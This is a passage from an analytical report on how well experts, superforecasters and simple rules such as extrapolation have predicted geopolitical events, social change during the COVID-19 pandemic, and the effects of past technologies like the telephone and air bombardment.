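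Arb found surprisingly few other studies that compared skilled generalists with specialists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. An unpublished extension of another study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts and found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. The evidence supports hiring people with good forecasting records, but not ignoring specialists.

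### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders is much smaller, but it includes comparisons with both specialists and simple rules. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 were proliferation specialists and nine were specialists in borders and secession.

Tetlock asked experts how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. He left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious, and chose ones where an attentive reader of the news could imagine a change.

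Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. The no-change forecast gave every event a 0% chance. The base-rate rule gave every event a probability equal to how often such events occurred over the period. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule had an unfair advantage. The table shows Brier scores.

| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | No-change forecast | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
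|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, proliferation specialists beat both rules and the non-specialists by a wide margin. Specialists gave higher probabilities than non-specialists to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years (72% on average, against 52%) and lower probabilities to the countries that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, concludes that a decision-maker should prefer the specialists' proliferation forecasts whatever level of risk would prompt action.

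On questions about borders, specialists and non-specialists both beat the simple rules, so educated people could foresee something about borders, but specialist knowledge gave no measurable advantage.

One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 suggests why proliferation was different. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred them. The forecaster expected exceptions in South Asia, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions, and in North Korea, which was five to ten years away from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pool reasoned from mechanisms in much the same way. The 1997 forecast also concerned a technology, though one already about 50 years old.

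The result depends on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries whose nuclear status changed, and the researchers counted Pakistan and North Korea twice because they had asked about them in both years. To test the finding, they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and then as if the weapons had spread across the Middle East. The specialists still did better in both cases, but the researchers attribute some of the specialists' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

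Forecasters who dismiss an unlikely disaster look skilled as long as it doesn't happen, so a single shock could have reversed a related result. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

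Long-range forecasts also require some arithmetic. If an event has the same chance $f$ of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ years is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

A 3% yearly chance of a national ban on robo-taxis becomes about 26% over ten years. Most forecasters who saw a real risk within five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Averaging people's forecasts reduced other errors. It helped most at 25 years, where simple averages of enough people's forecasts beat the base-rate rule on both topics.

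### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and domain experts and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally joined groups that mixed the two. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the shorter-term questions.

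By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

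Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. Experts were a better choice than members of the public, but someone who already had a trend line would have gained little from consulting either.

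The participants made large errors in forecasting technology. On four questions about AI progress, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

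Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about some climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

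The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their lead on the AI questions may reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge. The errors also fit the distinction between what a technology can do and how widely it is used. The AI questions were mostly about what a system could do in a test, while the amount of carbon captured depends on whether firms build the machines and somebody pays for them. Two climate questions are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that people who underestimate a capability will also underestimate its use.

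The study found experts and superforecasters equally accurate, but its experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk.

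### Why simple rules do well on these questions

The Forecasting Research Institute says simple rules did well in its tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly.

Suppose that 2% of the events in a set of questions happen. A forecaster who says 0% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.02. One who says 15% every time, which may feel suitably cautious, scores

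$$(0.15-0.02)^2 + 0.02(1-0.02) = 0.0365$$

That is almost twice as bad. Even a perfect forecaster could improve on the no-change forecast by only 0.02. People tend to overestimate the chances of rare events, as CXO Advisory notes from Tetlock's book, so most will do worse than a rule that assumes such events never happen.

Experts also struggle to beat extrapolation on slow-moving quantities, because these usually stay so close to their trend that a large adjustment adds error. Suppose the share of homes with solar panels usually stays within half a percentage point of its trend, and an expert who hears about a new subsidy adds two points to the trend forecast. This adjustment reduces the error only if the true share is more than one point above the trend, which seldom happens. The expert can therefore be right that the subsidy will raise the share and still make the forecast worse.

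The choice of questions therefore affects whether experts beat simple extrapolation. The organisers of the IARPA tournament excluded questions whose answers seemed nearly certain, which removed many easy successes for the no-change forecast. Tetlock similarly chose plausible nuclear powers for the 25-year study, and people beat the rule there. Where a prediction market exists, copying its price is another simple rule, and Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that no forecaster on a large public test had clearly beaten it.

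Average scores can also hide the cases that matter most to a government. A forecaster who always says 0% gets the worst possible score whenever something does happen, but this barely affects the average if such events are rare. They may become common after a technological shock, making the old base rates a poor guide. That wouldn't necessarily make experts better than extrapolation. Tetlock's first study ran through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the average expert didn't beat extrapolation over the whole period.

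Few of the questions in these four projects were about how people respond to a technology. Tetlock's early questions covered elections, policies and economies, and the Good Judgment Project's covered leaders, conflicts and negotiations. The questions from the 2022 tournament scored so far are mostly about weapons, energy and AI benchmarks, though some due in 2030 will cover employment. None of the projects tested whether experts could predict a change in public trust, a consumer boycott or a new social habit. The Forecasting Collaborative's pandemic tournaments came closer, because they asked for forecasts of people's attitudes and feelings during a shock.

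## Forecasts of social change during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to check experts' forecasts of how a society would respond to a sudden shock against a detailed record of what happened. Psychologists had theories about how disease and isolation affect people. Pollsters and universities were already tracking Americans' moods and attitudes every month, and such good data exist for few technological shocks.

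A disease differs from a technology in ways that limit the comparison. People can usually decide whether to use a new product, but they had no such choice about the virus or the government orders that closed schools and workplaces. Companies profit when a technology spreads and lobby for it, and most technologies take years to reach a whole population. Above all, nearly everyone wanted the pandemic to end, so moods and habits could return to normal afterwards, whereas a successful technology usually stays. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about the first months after a shock than about lasting change.

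### The tournaments

In spring 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of scientists to forecast 12 monthly series for the United States. Three were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, all estimated from the words people used on Twitter. Another three were support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation, measured as the gap between the two parties' supporters in their approval of the president.

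The other six series measured bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. Each had an explicit version, based on what people said when asked, and an implicit version, based on how quickly they sorted words and faces on a computer. The organisers chose series that existing theories linked to disease or isolation, which should have helped the experts.

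Every team received the same figures for January 2017 to March 2020. Eighty-six teams then forecast an average of about four series each, month by month from May 2020 to April 2021. In November 2020 the organisers showed these teams how they had done so far, supplied data up to September, and invited them to revise their forecasts for the remaining six months. Another 34 teams joined then, bringing the total to 120.

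For comparison, 802 members of the public made forecasts in June 2020 from the same data. They were not quite typical Americans, since their average age was 30, 63% had finished college, and all had to be able to fill in a spreadsheet.

The organisers also tested three simple rules. The historical mean predicts that a series will return to its past average. The random walk starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from the past, making it a noisy form of the no-change forecast. The linear trend fits a straight line to a randomly chosen stretch of past data and extends it. A computer ran each rule 10,000 times to show how well someone would do by applying it without much thought.

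### Scientists against the public and simple rules

The organisers scored each forecast with MASE, which divides its average error by the typical monthly change in past data. The table counts the series on which scientists were more accurate by more than chance would easily explain.

| Comparison | May 2020 forecasts | November 2020 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists beat all three simple rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
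| Scientists beat the average of the three rules | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Scientists beat the public | 4 of 12 | No public sample |

In May, scientists beat every forecasting rule on only one measure, the explicit stereotype about gender and careers. In November, they beat every rule on all four measures of racial bias and on the implicit gender stereotype. They never did so on any measure of politics or well-being, and their November forecasts of polarisation had errors about twice as large as those of the linear trend.

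The Collaborative found no overall difference in accuracy between scientists and the public. Scientists were more accurate on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two gender stereotypes, but only the result for life satisfaction had strong statistical support.

Social scientists were probably slightly more accurate than the public, but their advantage was too small to be of much use to a government. The estimated difference favoured the scientists on 11 of the 12 series, though usually by very little. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, a longer manuscript of the same study by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, reports that scientists have a clear overall lead if the gap is assumed to be the same on every series. Even under that assumption, being a scientist explains only about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

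### Was the comparison fair?

To beat all three rules, a forecaster has to beat the best of them, and nobody knows which rule is best until afterwards. In May 2020, a government choosing among the rules would have had to guess whether life satisfaction would return to its average, stay where it was or follow its trend.

Grossmann and colleagues defend the strict test by comparing it to nuclear safety testing. A reactor that passes its safety tests on average may still melt down, so it has to pass every one. This makes sense for reactors, but a client choosing between experts and a simple rule has to pick the rule in advance. Comparing the scientists with the average of the three rules therefore seems more useful to that client. The scientists beat that average on three series in May and seven in November.

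In November the rules' errors were on average 1.43 times as large as the scientists', so the scientists' errors were about 30% smaller. The Collaborative calls this difference small. It would be useful on many questions, though the scientists most clearly beat the rules on measures of bias and were less accurate than the average on polarisation.

The test was also easier for the scientists because the rules used random draws, which can make a rule less accurate than the plain version people would actually use. This made almost no difference for most series, but the plain historical average did noticeably better than the randomised one for life satisfaction and the explicit gender stereotype. Grossmann and colleagues say that the scientists did worse on both series than a simple average of the last 12 months. The gender stereotype was the only series on which the scientists beat all three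 rules in May, and that win may have depended on randomisation making a rule less accurate.

The study also leaves open how well the scientists would have done as a group. The organisers scored each team separately and then compared typical scores. A government could instead have averaged the teams' forecasts, and the error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the forecasts in it. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the forecasts and $y$ is the outcome, then

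$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i - y\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f_i - y\right|$$

Suppose one team predicts that 40% of voters will support a party, another predicts 48%, and the result is 45%. The teams miss by 5 and 3 points, an average of 4. Their average forecast is 44%, which misses by only 1. Averaging helps here only because the teams erred in opposite directions. If both had guessed too low, the error of their average forecast would have equaled their average error.

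The Collaborative drew a smoothed curve through each group's forecasts and compared the curves by eye, but did not score them against the simple rules. The scientists' curve was closer to the outcome on five series and the public's on one, and the two overlapped on the other six. On five of those six, both curves were far from the outcome. Many forecasters had started from the same recent figures and made similar mistakes, so pooling forecasts would probably have helped less here than it did in the geopolitical tournaments.

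### Errors right after the shock

In the first tournament, forecasts were more accurate for the last six months (average MASE, an error measure, of 2.59) than for the first six (3.16), although forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they reach.

Many of the series moved unusually far in the first months of the pandemic and then began returning to their earlier levels. The teams tended to start from the latest figures and predict too little change. Their forecasts were therefore least accurate while people's attitudes and moods were most disturbed, and improved as life returned to normal. For example, negative emotion on Twitter swung by more than one standard deviation over the year, while the average forecast moved much less.

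Scores were therefore better in the second half partly because the shock was wearing off. A forecast that assumes a shock will change nothing scores well once the effects have passed. The effects of a technological shock may persist or grow, and the same forecast would then keep getting worse.

Scientists were also poor at predicting when outcomes would change. Grossmann and colleagues measured whether forecasts rose and fell in the same months as the outcomes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.05 for scientists and 0.06 for the public in the first tournament, and 0.07 for scientists in the second.

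### What new data added

To estimate how much a few months of data from after the shock improves forecasts, the Forecasting Collaborative compared the May and autumn forecasts of teams that had entered both tournaments, using the same period, November 2020 to April 2021. The average MASE fell from 2.54 for the May forecasts to 1.99 for the autumn forecasts, which were made with six more months of data, an improvement of about 22%.

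The autumn forecasts also covered a shorter period, six months at most instead of twelve. The Collaborative thinks the new data mattered more than the shorter period, because later months had not been harder to predict in the first tournament. But that pattern may only reflect the recovery, so the evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a government needs to replace a forecast made just before or during a shock as soon as the first figures arrive.

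The teams that joined in November were just as accurate as those that revised earlier forecasts. The newcomers had only the data, while the returning teams had also seen their earlier mistakes and had half a year longer to think about the problem. This result doesn't support Tetlock and Mellers's expectation that feedback improves forecasters, though a single round of feedback is a weak test of it.

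On 11 of the 12 series, teams that did well in the first tournament also tended to do well in the second, which is some evidence of lasting skill. But the relationship was modest, and only one of the first tournament's winning teams also won in the second. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters were much more consistent, but they answered many more questions, which makes it easier to tell skill from luck.

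New data can also include the effects of events that nobody foresaw. In late May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. The first forecasts of bias against African Americans were too high and among the least accurate in the tournament. In November, when scientists had data from the summer, their forecasts beat every simple rule on both measures of that bias. The Collaborative suggests that the protests changed racial attitudes, but calls this explanation speculative. If this is right, even an excellent theory of how protests affect prejudice would have helped little in April, when nobody knew there would be protests on that scale.

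### Which teams did better

About half the forecasts used a statistical model of past data, and around 40% relied on theory or intuition alone. Forecasts based on theory or intuition were no more accurate than the public's. Those that used past data were moderately more accurate, and forecasts made without data did not do better on any series.

Simple models were also more accurate than complicated ones. One of the winning forecasts in November came from a team that expected life satisfaction to return slowly to its pre-pandemic average. Teams that factored in the expected course of the pandemic, or considered how events might have gone differently, did no better than teams that didn't.

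Forecasts based on theory were sometimes the most accurate. In May, the team that best forecast Republican support cited research suggesting that people become more conservative when they feel threatened. But the best forecast of life satisfaction that month was a guess made without any information. When dozens of teams compete, some will usually do well by luck, so the winners' methods are weaker evidence than the averages across all teams.

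Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic or previously entered a forecasting tournament. A team's confidence in its forecast, or in its own expertise, was unrelated to its accuracy. A government choosing advisers should therefore consider their publications on the topic and disregard their confidence.

All these effects were small. Publications on the topic explained 0.7% of the variation in accuracy, and tournament experience and model complexity explained about 1% each. All the methods and team characteristics together explained about 4%. Most of the explained variation came from which series a team was forecasting. Average errors in May ranged from 1.04 on the easiest series to 5.92 on the hardest.

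Some teams also forecast the number of cases and deaths from COVID-19. Grossmann and colleagues checked whether teams that predicted the disease better also predicted social change better, and found no clear relationship. Few teams supplied the necessary forecasts, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

### Quick judgments by psychologists

The teams in these tournaments had data, weeks to work and a spreadsheet of past trends, while experts who talk to journalists usually have none of these. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) studied this second, more common kind of forecast in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*.

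Researchers first searched English-language news from mid-March to mid-May 2020 and found 719 statements by 213 psychologists about the pandemic's effects. Just over a quarter were predictions, and about as many concerned topics outside the speaker's field. Nearly half came with no reason. The reasons psychologists did give were usually current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and only about a fifth referred to research. Journalists may have cut references to research, but they were just as rare in articles psychologists wrote themselves.

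The researchers then surveyed 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, in April and early May 2020. They asked whether features of American life would increase or decrease, and by how much. They could check ten of the answers after six months and five after a year. The table shows how many scientists got the direction of change right.

| Feature of American life | Right after 6 months | Right after 12 months |
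|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | No data |
| Trust in other people | 61% | No data |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | No data |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | No data |
| Individualism | 35% | No data |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | No data |
| Birth rate | Not checked | 54% |

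Scientists' forecasts of social change during the pandemic were on average 50.5% accurate after six months, about the same as tossing a coin, and 35.1% accurate after a year. A sample of 394 Americans were about as accurate. Scientists who claimed expertise in a topic were no more accurate on it than other scientists, and professors were no more accurate than graduate students.

Hutcherson and colleagues' result on expertise seems to conflict with the tournaments, where teams that had published on the topic did slightly better. But their study relied on people's own descriptions of their expertise, and in the tournaments, teams that were more confident in their expertise didn't do better either. The tournament teams also had time to apply what they knew.

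The scientists' average of 50.5% is close to what coin tosses would give, but it depends on only ten outcomes because the scientists largely agreed with one another. Most were right about depression but wrong about life satisfaction. If life satisfaction had fallen as most of them expected, the average would have been about seven points higher. The evidence rules out great foresight, but it is too limited to show whether the scientists had modest skill or none.

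The researchers scored each scientist separately, but the table suggests that a majority vote would have been right on five of the ten features after six months and wrong on four, with a tie on traditional values. The scientists did no better than laypeople, but the study did not include a trend line for comparison, so it is unclear whether either group would have beaten extrapolation.

Nearly nine in ten scientists correctly expected depression to rise in the first six months. Most apparently also expected it to remain higher after a year, and only 9% correctly predicted the direction of change at that point. Someone who understood why isolation makes people depressed could easily have made both forecasts. Predicting the one-year change correctly required knowing how long the effect would last and how quickly people would adapt.

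The scientists also overestimated the size of the change on three of the four features where they beat chance after six months. More confident people got the direction right slightly more often but overestimated the size by more. Both scientists and laypeople expected worse outcomes than occurred.

Psychologists also had trouble judging social changes that had already happened, so the strangeness of the year may not fully explain their poor forecasts. In late October and early November, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists how the same features of American life had changed over the previous six months. The scientists were right about the direction of change 51.9% of the time, and laypeople's accuracy improved by at least as much as theirs. This is some evidence against Armstrong's view that experts are useful for judging current conditions, though most of the relevant data were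 still unpublished and the scientists had to rely heavily on the news.

The same survey casts doubt on another defence, that the warnings came true less often because people acted on them. If governments had prevented a rise in unhappiness, experts looking back should have noticed that it hadn't happened. Instead, their judgements of what had happened were often more extreme than the earlier forecasts.

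When 203 Americans were asked in 2021 who would best predict the pandemic's effects on matters such as depression and violence, psychologists came near the top, well ahead of economists and politicians.

### Advice that held up

A review in *Nature* found a much better record for a different kind of expert statement. In April 2020, Jay Van Bavel and 41 colleagues published *Using social and behavioural science to support COVID-19 pandemic response*, which many governments used to plan their policies. The review, *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2024), checked 19 of that paper's claims against later research.

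Two teams with 72 reviewers in total assessed 747 articles. For each claim, they rated the strength of the evidence, whether the effect was in the expected direction, and how large it seemed to be. They found relevant evidence on 18 claims and judged 16 of them correct in direction. No advice consistently had the opposite of its intended effect.

The claims with the best support included these:

- Health messages work better when they come from people the audience trusts, such as local or religious leaders.
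- Warning people about false information before they see it makes them less likely to believe it.
- Political polarisation gets in the way of efforts to control a disease.
- Societies that put freedom ahead of security find it harder to coordinate in a pandemic.

Two claims failed because messages that stressed the benefit to the reader, or the protection of other people, had no measurable effect on behaviour in real settings. The reviewers found no evidence either way on the remaining claim, that officials should say "physical distancing" instead of "social distancing".

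The 16 successes in the review are evidence that behavioural scientists knew something useful in April 2020, but they are less impressive than they look. Ten of the supported effects were small. For 13 of the 18 claims, the only evidence came from surveys or limited laboratory studies, many of which measured what people said they would do. The researchers who gave the advice also helped to grade it, although an independent team graded it too and both teams had to agree.

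Some of the claims were also hard to get wrong, such as that marginalised communities needed more targeted health information, or that leaders "might try" to encourage cooperation by saying that others were already cooperating. Ruggeri and colleagues reworded many of the claims to match the evidence, and they recommend that scientists make more precise claims in future. They did not ask laypeople to judge the claims beforehand. Many people might have guessed that trusted leaders are more persuasive, so the review can't show how much of the success was due to expertise.

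The choice of which claims to grade also matters. *How social & behavioural science can support COVID-19 pandemic response* (2020), a summary of an early version, includes the claim that divorce, marriage and birth rates typically surge under major stress. This is closer to a forecast of how a whole society will behave than most of the advice is, but it was not among the 19 claims the reviewers graded.

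Collins (2023), in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, objects that one sober article can't vindicate a whole field. He points to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who worked on both the 2020 article and the later review. On 29 February 2020 Sunstein wrote that many people were more frightened of the virus than they had reason to be, and attributed this to a common error in reasoning about probability. Four weeks later he was arguing that people could hardly be too careful. Sunstein mainly misjudged the danger of the disease, not the public's response to it, but his mistake shows how an expert can use a sound finding about behaviour to support a bad judgment.

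### Why good advice and bad forecasts can coexist

Ruggeri and colleagues mostly graded claims about a single influence, such as that more people will follow a message if a trusted person delivers it. Participants in the tournaments and the survey instead predicted the combined result of every influence on a whole country. An expert can be right about the effect of one influence and still be wrong about the combined result.

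Suppose four things affect a country's average life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10, in the first six months of a pandemic.

| Influence (invented data) | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Fear of illness | −0.2 |
| Lost jobs and isolation | −0.3 |
| Government payments | +0.2 |
| More time at home with family | +0.4 |
| Total change | +0.1 |

A psychologist who has studied isolation for twenty years may be right that isolation makes people less satisfied, but wrong to predict that overall satisfaction will fall. To predict even the direction of the overall change, the psychologist would need to know the size of all four effects. *When expert predictions fail* (2024) argues that social science theories generally don't specify how large effects are. The Forecasting Collaborative adds that published studies often overestimate effect sizes.

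The evidence supports the claim that experts can often predict the direction of one effect while other things stay the same. The broader claim that they can predict direction but not size goes a little too far, because Hutcherson and colleagues scored only direction in their main test and the scientists still did no better than chance.

Forecasts must also get the timing right. The advice reviewed in *Nature* gave no dates, and the reviewers could count a claim as correct whenever the evidence appeared. The tournament teams had to make a prediction for each month. If a public health campaign raised trust in the spring and the effect was gone by autumn, the advice would be good, but a forecast of higher trust in December would be wrong.

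The pandemic evidence thus gives some support to Pool's approach of reasoning from a mechanism when the client wants to know what to do. A city introducing robo-taxis could reasonably accept an adviser's prediction that a trusted local figure would reassure some passengers. It would have much less reason to believe the same adviser's forecast of how many residents will trust the cars next year. The pandemic results suggest basing that forecast on past data and a simple model, then making a new one once the cars have been on the streets for a few months.

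## Were the social effects of earlier technologies foreseen?

The pandemic tournaments lasted a year, but a successful technology can change a society for decades. The few researchers who have systematically graded old predictions over such long periods found that most predictions about new technologies failed, and that people predicted the effects of technical changes less accurately than the changes themselves.

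### Machines and their effects

The most direct comparison of predictions with outcomes is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which covers predictions Americans made in those fifty years, some about technical changes and some about their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. This was a generous standard, since even the newest prediction had had 36 years to come true.

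Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical changes. For both kinds of prediction, people with general technical knowledge did slightly better at most, and specific expertise had no relationship with accuracy. This fits Armstrong's view that knowledge beyond the basics adds almost nothing. But Wise looked at technical expertise, which isn't obviously the right kind for predicting how people will react.

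Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, although the no-change forecast did well in short tournaments. People usually bother to predict that something will stay the same only when others expect it to change, so their predictions are a poor guide to how a no-change rule would do across all questions.

It is tempting to conclude from Wise that people are harder to predict than machines. There is a problem with this, because a prediction about the effect of a future machine is really two predictions. The machine has to arrive, and then it has to have the expected effect:

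$$P(\text{machine and effect}) = P(\text{machine}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{machine})$$

Suppose 50% of the machines a forecaster predicts get built, and the forecaster is right about 80% of the effects of those machines. Only 40% of all the forecaster's predictions about effects will come true, so the forecaster will look worse at predicting society than at predicting machines, despite understanding society better. A fairer test would use only machines that already existed when people made their predictions, as the telephone did for most of the forecasts about it.

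The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned leading futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade all of them.

According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges with scientific and industrial experience independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 one that was simply wrong, and 5 one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

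Albright used a strict rule, counting a forecast as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower. If six judges rated a forecast 2, one rated it 1 and one rated it 4, it would average 2.125 and fail, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them, so they seem to have been badly overconfident. The judges gave some of their best ratings to widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

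About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright explains that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could reason from a trend, but they had no similar trend for human hibernation.

This supports extrapolation, though Albright came up with his explanation after seeing which forecasts had succeeded. As Muehlhauser points out, Albright also had no baseline, such as a poll of other experts from 1967. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't tell why from their data. They found that expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts about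 when.

Some of the successful forecasts concerned the social response. Kahn and Wiener, for example, correctly predicted that businesses would choose to buy computers. But a forecast that most firms will use computers leaves out much of what a government would want to know, such as which clerks will lose their jobs and whether citizens will object to the records that firms keep. Falling prices helped forecasters predict adoption, but were much less useful for predicting these other effects.

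### The telephone

Pool developed his method of predicting people's habits from costs partly by studying old forecasts about the telephone. He collected predictions made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War and asked which had been accurate and why.

According to Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool found it somewhat hard to say what distinguished the better forecasters of the telephone, but he thought the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. Few people had done so. Most predictions were about when the telephone would be available, how people might use it, what side effects it would have or which social goals it would serve, and they included little analysis of who would pay for it.

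Alexander Graham Bell was one of the exceptions. In 1878 he wrote from London to the backers of a new telephone company, proposing that wires run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. Later, other wires would join the central offices of different cities.

A little arithmetic shows why it helped to think about engineering and money at once. Connecting every pair of $n$ customers directly takes

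$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

wires, which is 499,500 for a town with 1,000 telephones. With a central office, the same town needs only 1,000. Someone who knew this could see that an ordinary shop might one day afford a line, and that its owner could use it to talk to any customer or supplier who also had one. Someone who thought of telephones only as private wires between two buildings would have expected a few rich people and large firms to own them.

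Neither technical nor commercial knowledge alone was enough to foresee the telephone's importance. The inventor Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value at the time. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000.

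Extrapolating from the telegraph's growth would have supported Orton's decision. American Heritage reports that his telegraph company had more than 7,000 offices and carried nearly 20 million messages that year, over 300% more than a decade earlier. The decision still looks poor, because the price was less than 0.2% of the company's assets. Even someone who thought the telephone would probably fail might have paid that much in case it succeeded.

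Some of the worst forecasts about the telephone came from people who knew little about it or the institutions it would affect. Several journalists and reformers, none of whom developed telephones or specialized in policing, expected it to defeat crime because victims and witnesses could call the police at once. They did not account for criminals using telephones too.

This is some of the better evidence for the domain-knowledge view, but it calls for caution because Bell was advising the company that would build the system he described. If investors follow a plan and it works, its success shows influence as well as foresight. Book and Frontani make a similar point about the Internet. They think published predictions set an agenda for inventors and so affected which products people got.

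The other reason is that Bell gave later historians more than one vision of the telephone to choose from. In 1876 he impressed the judges at an exhibition in Philadelphia by sending Hamlet's soliloquy down the line, and the first transmission from Boston to New York was "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ. Someone who wanted to show that Bell had mistaken the telephone for a broadcasting device could cite these demonstrations and leave out the letter.

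Book and Frontani reduced this problem by choosing their sources before looking at individual forecasts. They used Pool's method to classify 244 predictions about the Internet from 1993 to 1995, taken from *The New York Times*, *Wired*, other popular publications and one influential book. Many people expected the Internet to transform the economy, improve schools, make the world more democratic and fail to protect privacy, but such broad predictions are hard to score.

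### Air bombardment

British officials in the 1920s and 1930s had to predict how civilians would react to bombing on a scale nobody had experienced. *The Expected Consequences* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, describes how they made their predictions.

In 1924 the British Air Staff estimated that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. It divided the 1,088 casualties from 16 night raids on London in 1917 and 1918 by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. More than 40% of the casualties came from two raids, and the total included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells.

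By 1937 most senior officials in Britain's civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from, but they went on multiplying it by larger and larger estimates of the tonnage the German air force could drop. That year a government committee assumed that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

Officials also expected panic. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control crowds fleeing the city and keep order at railway stations. In 1938, eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Given the government's casualty estimates, that would have meant about 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions within six months.

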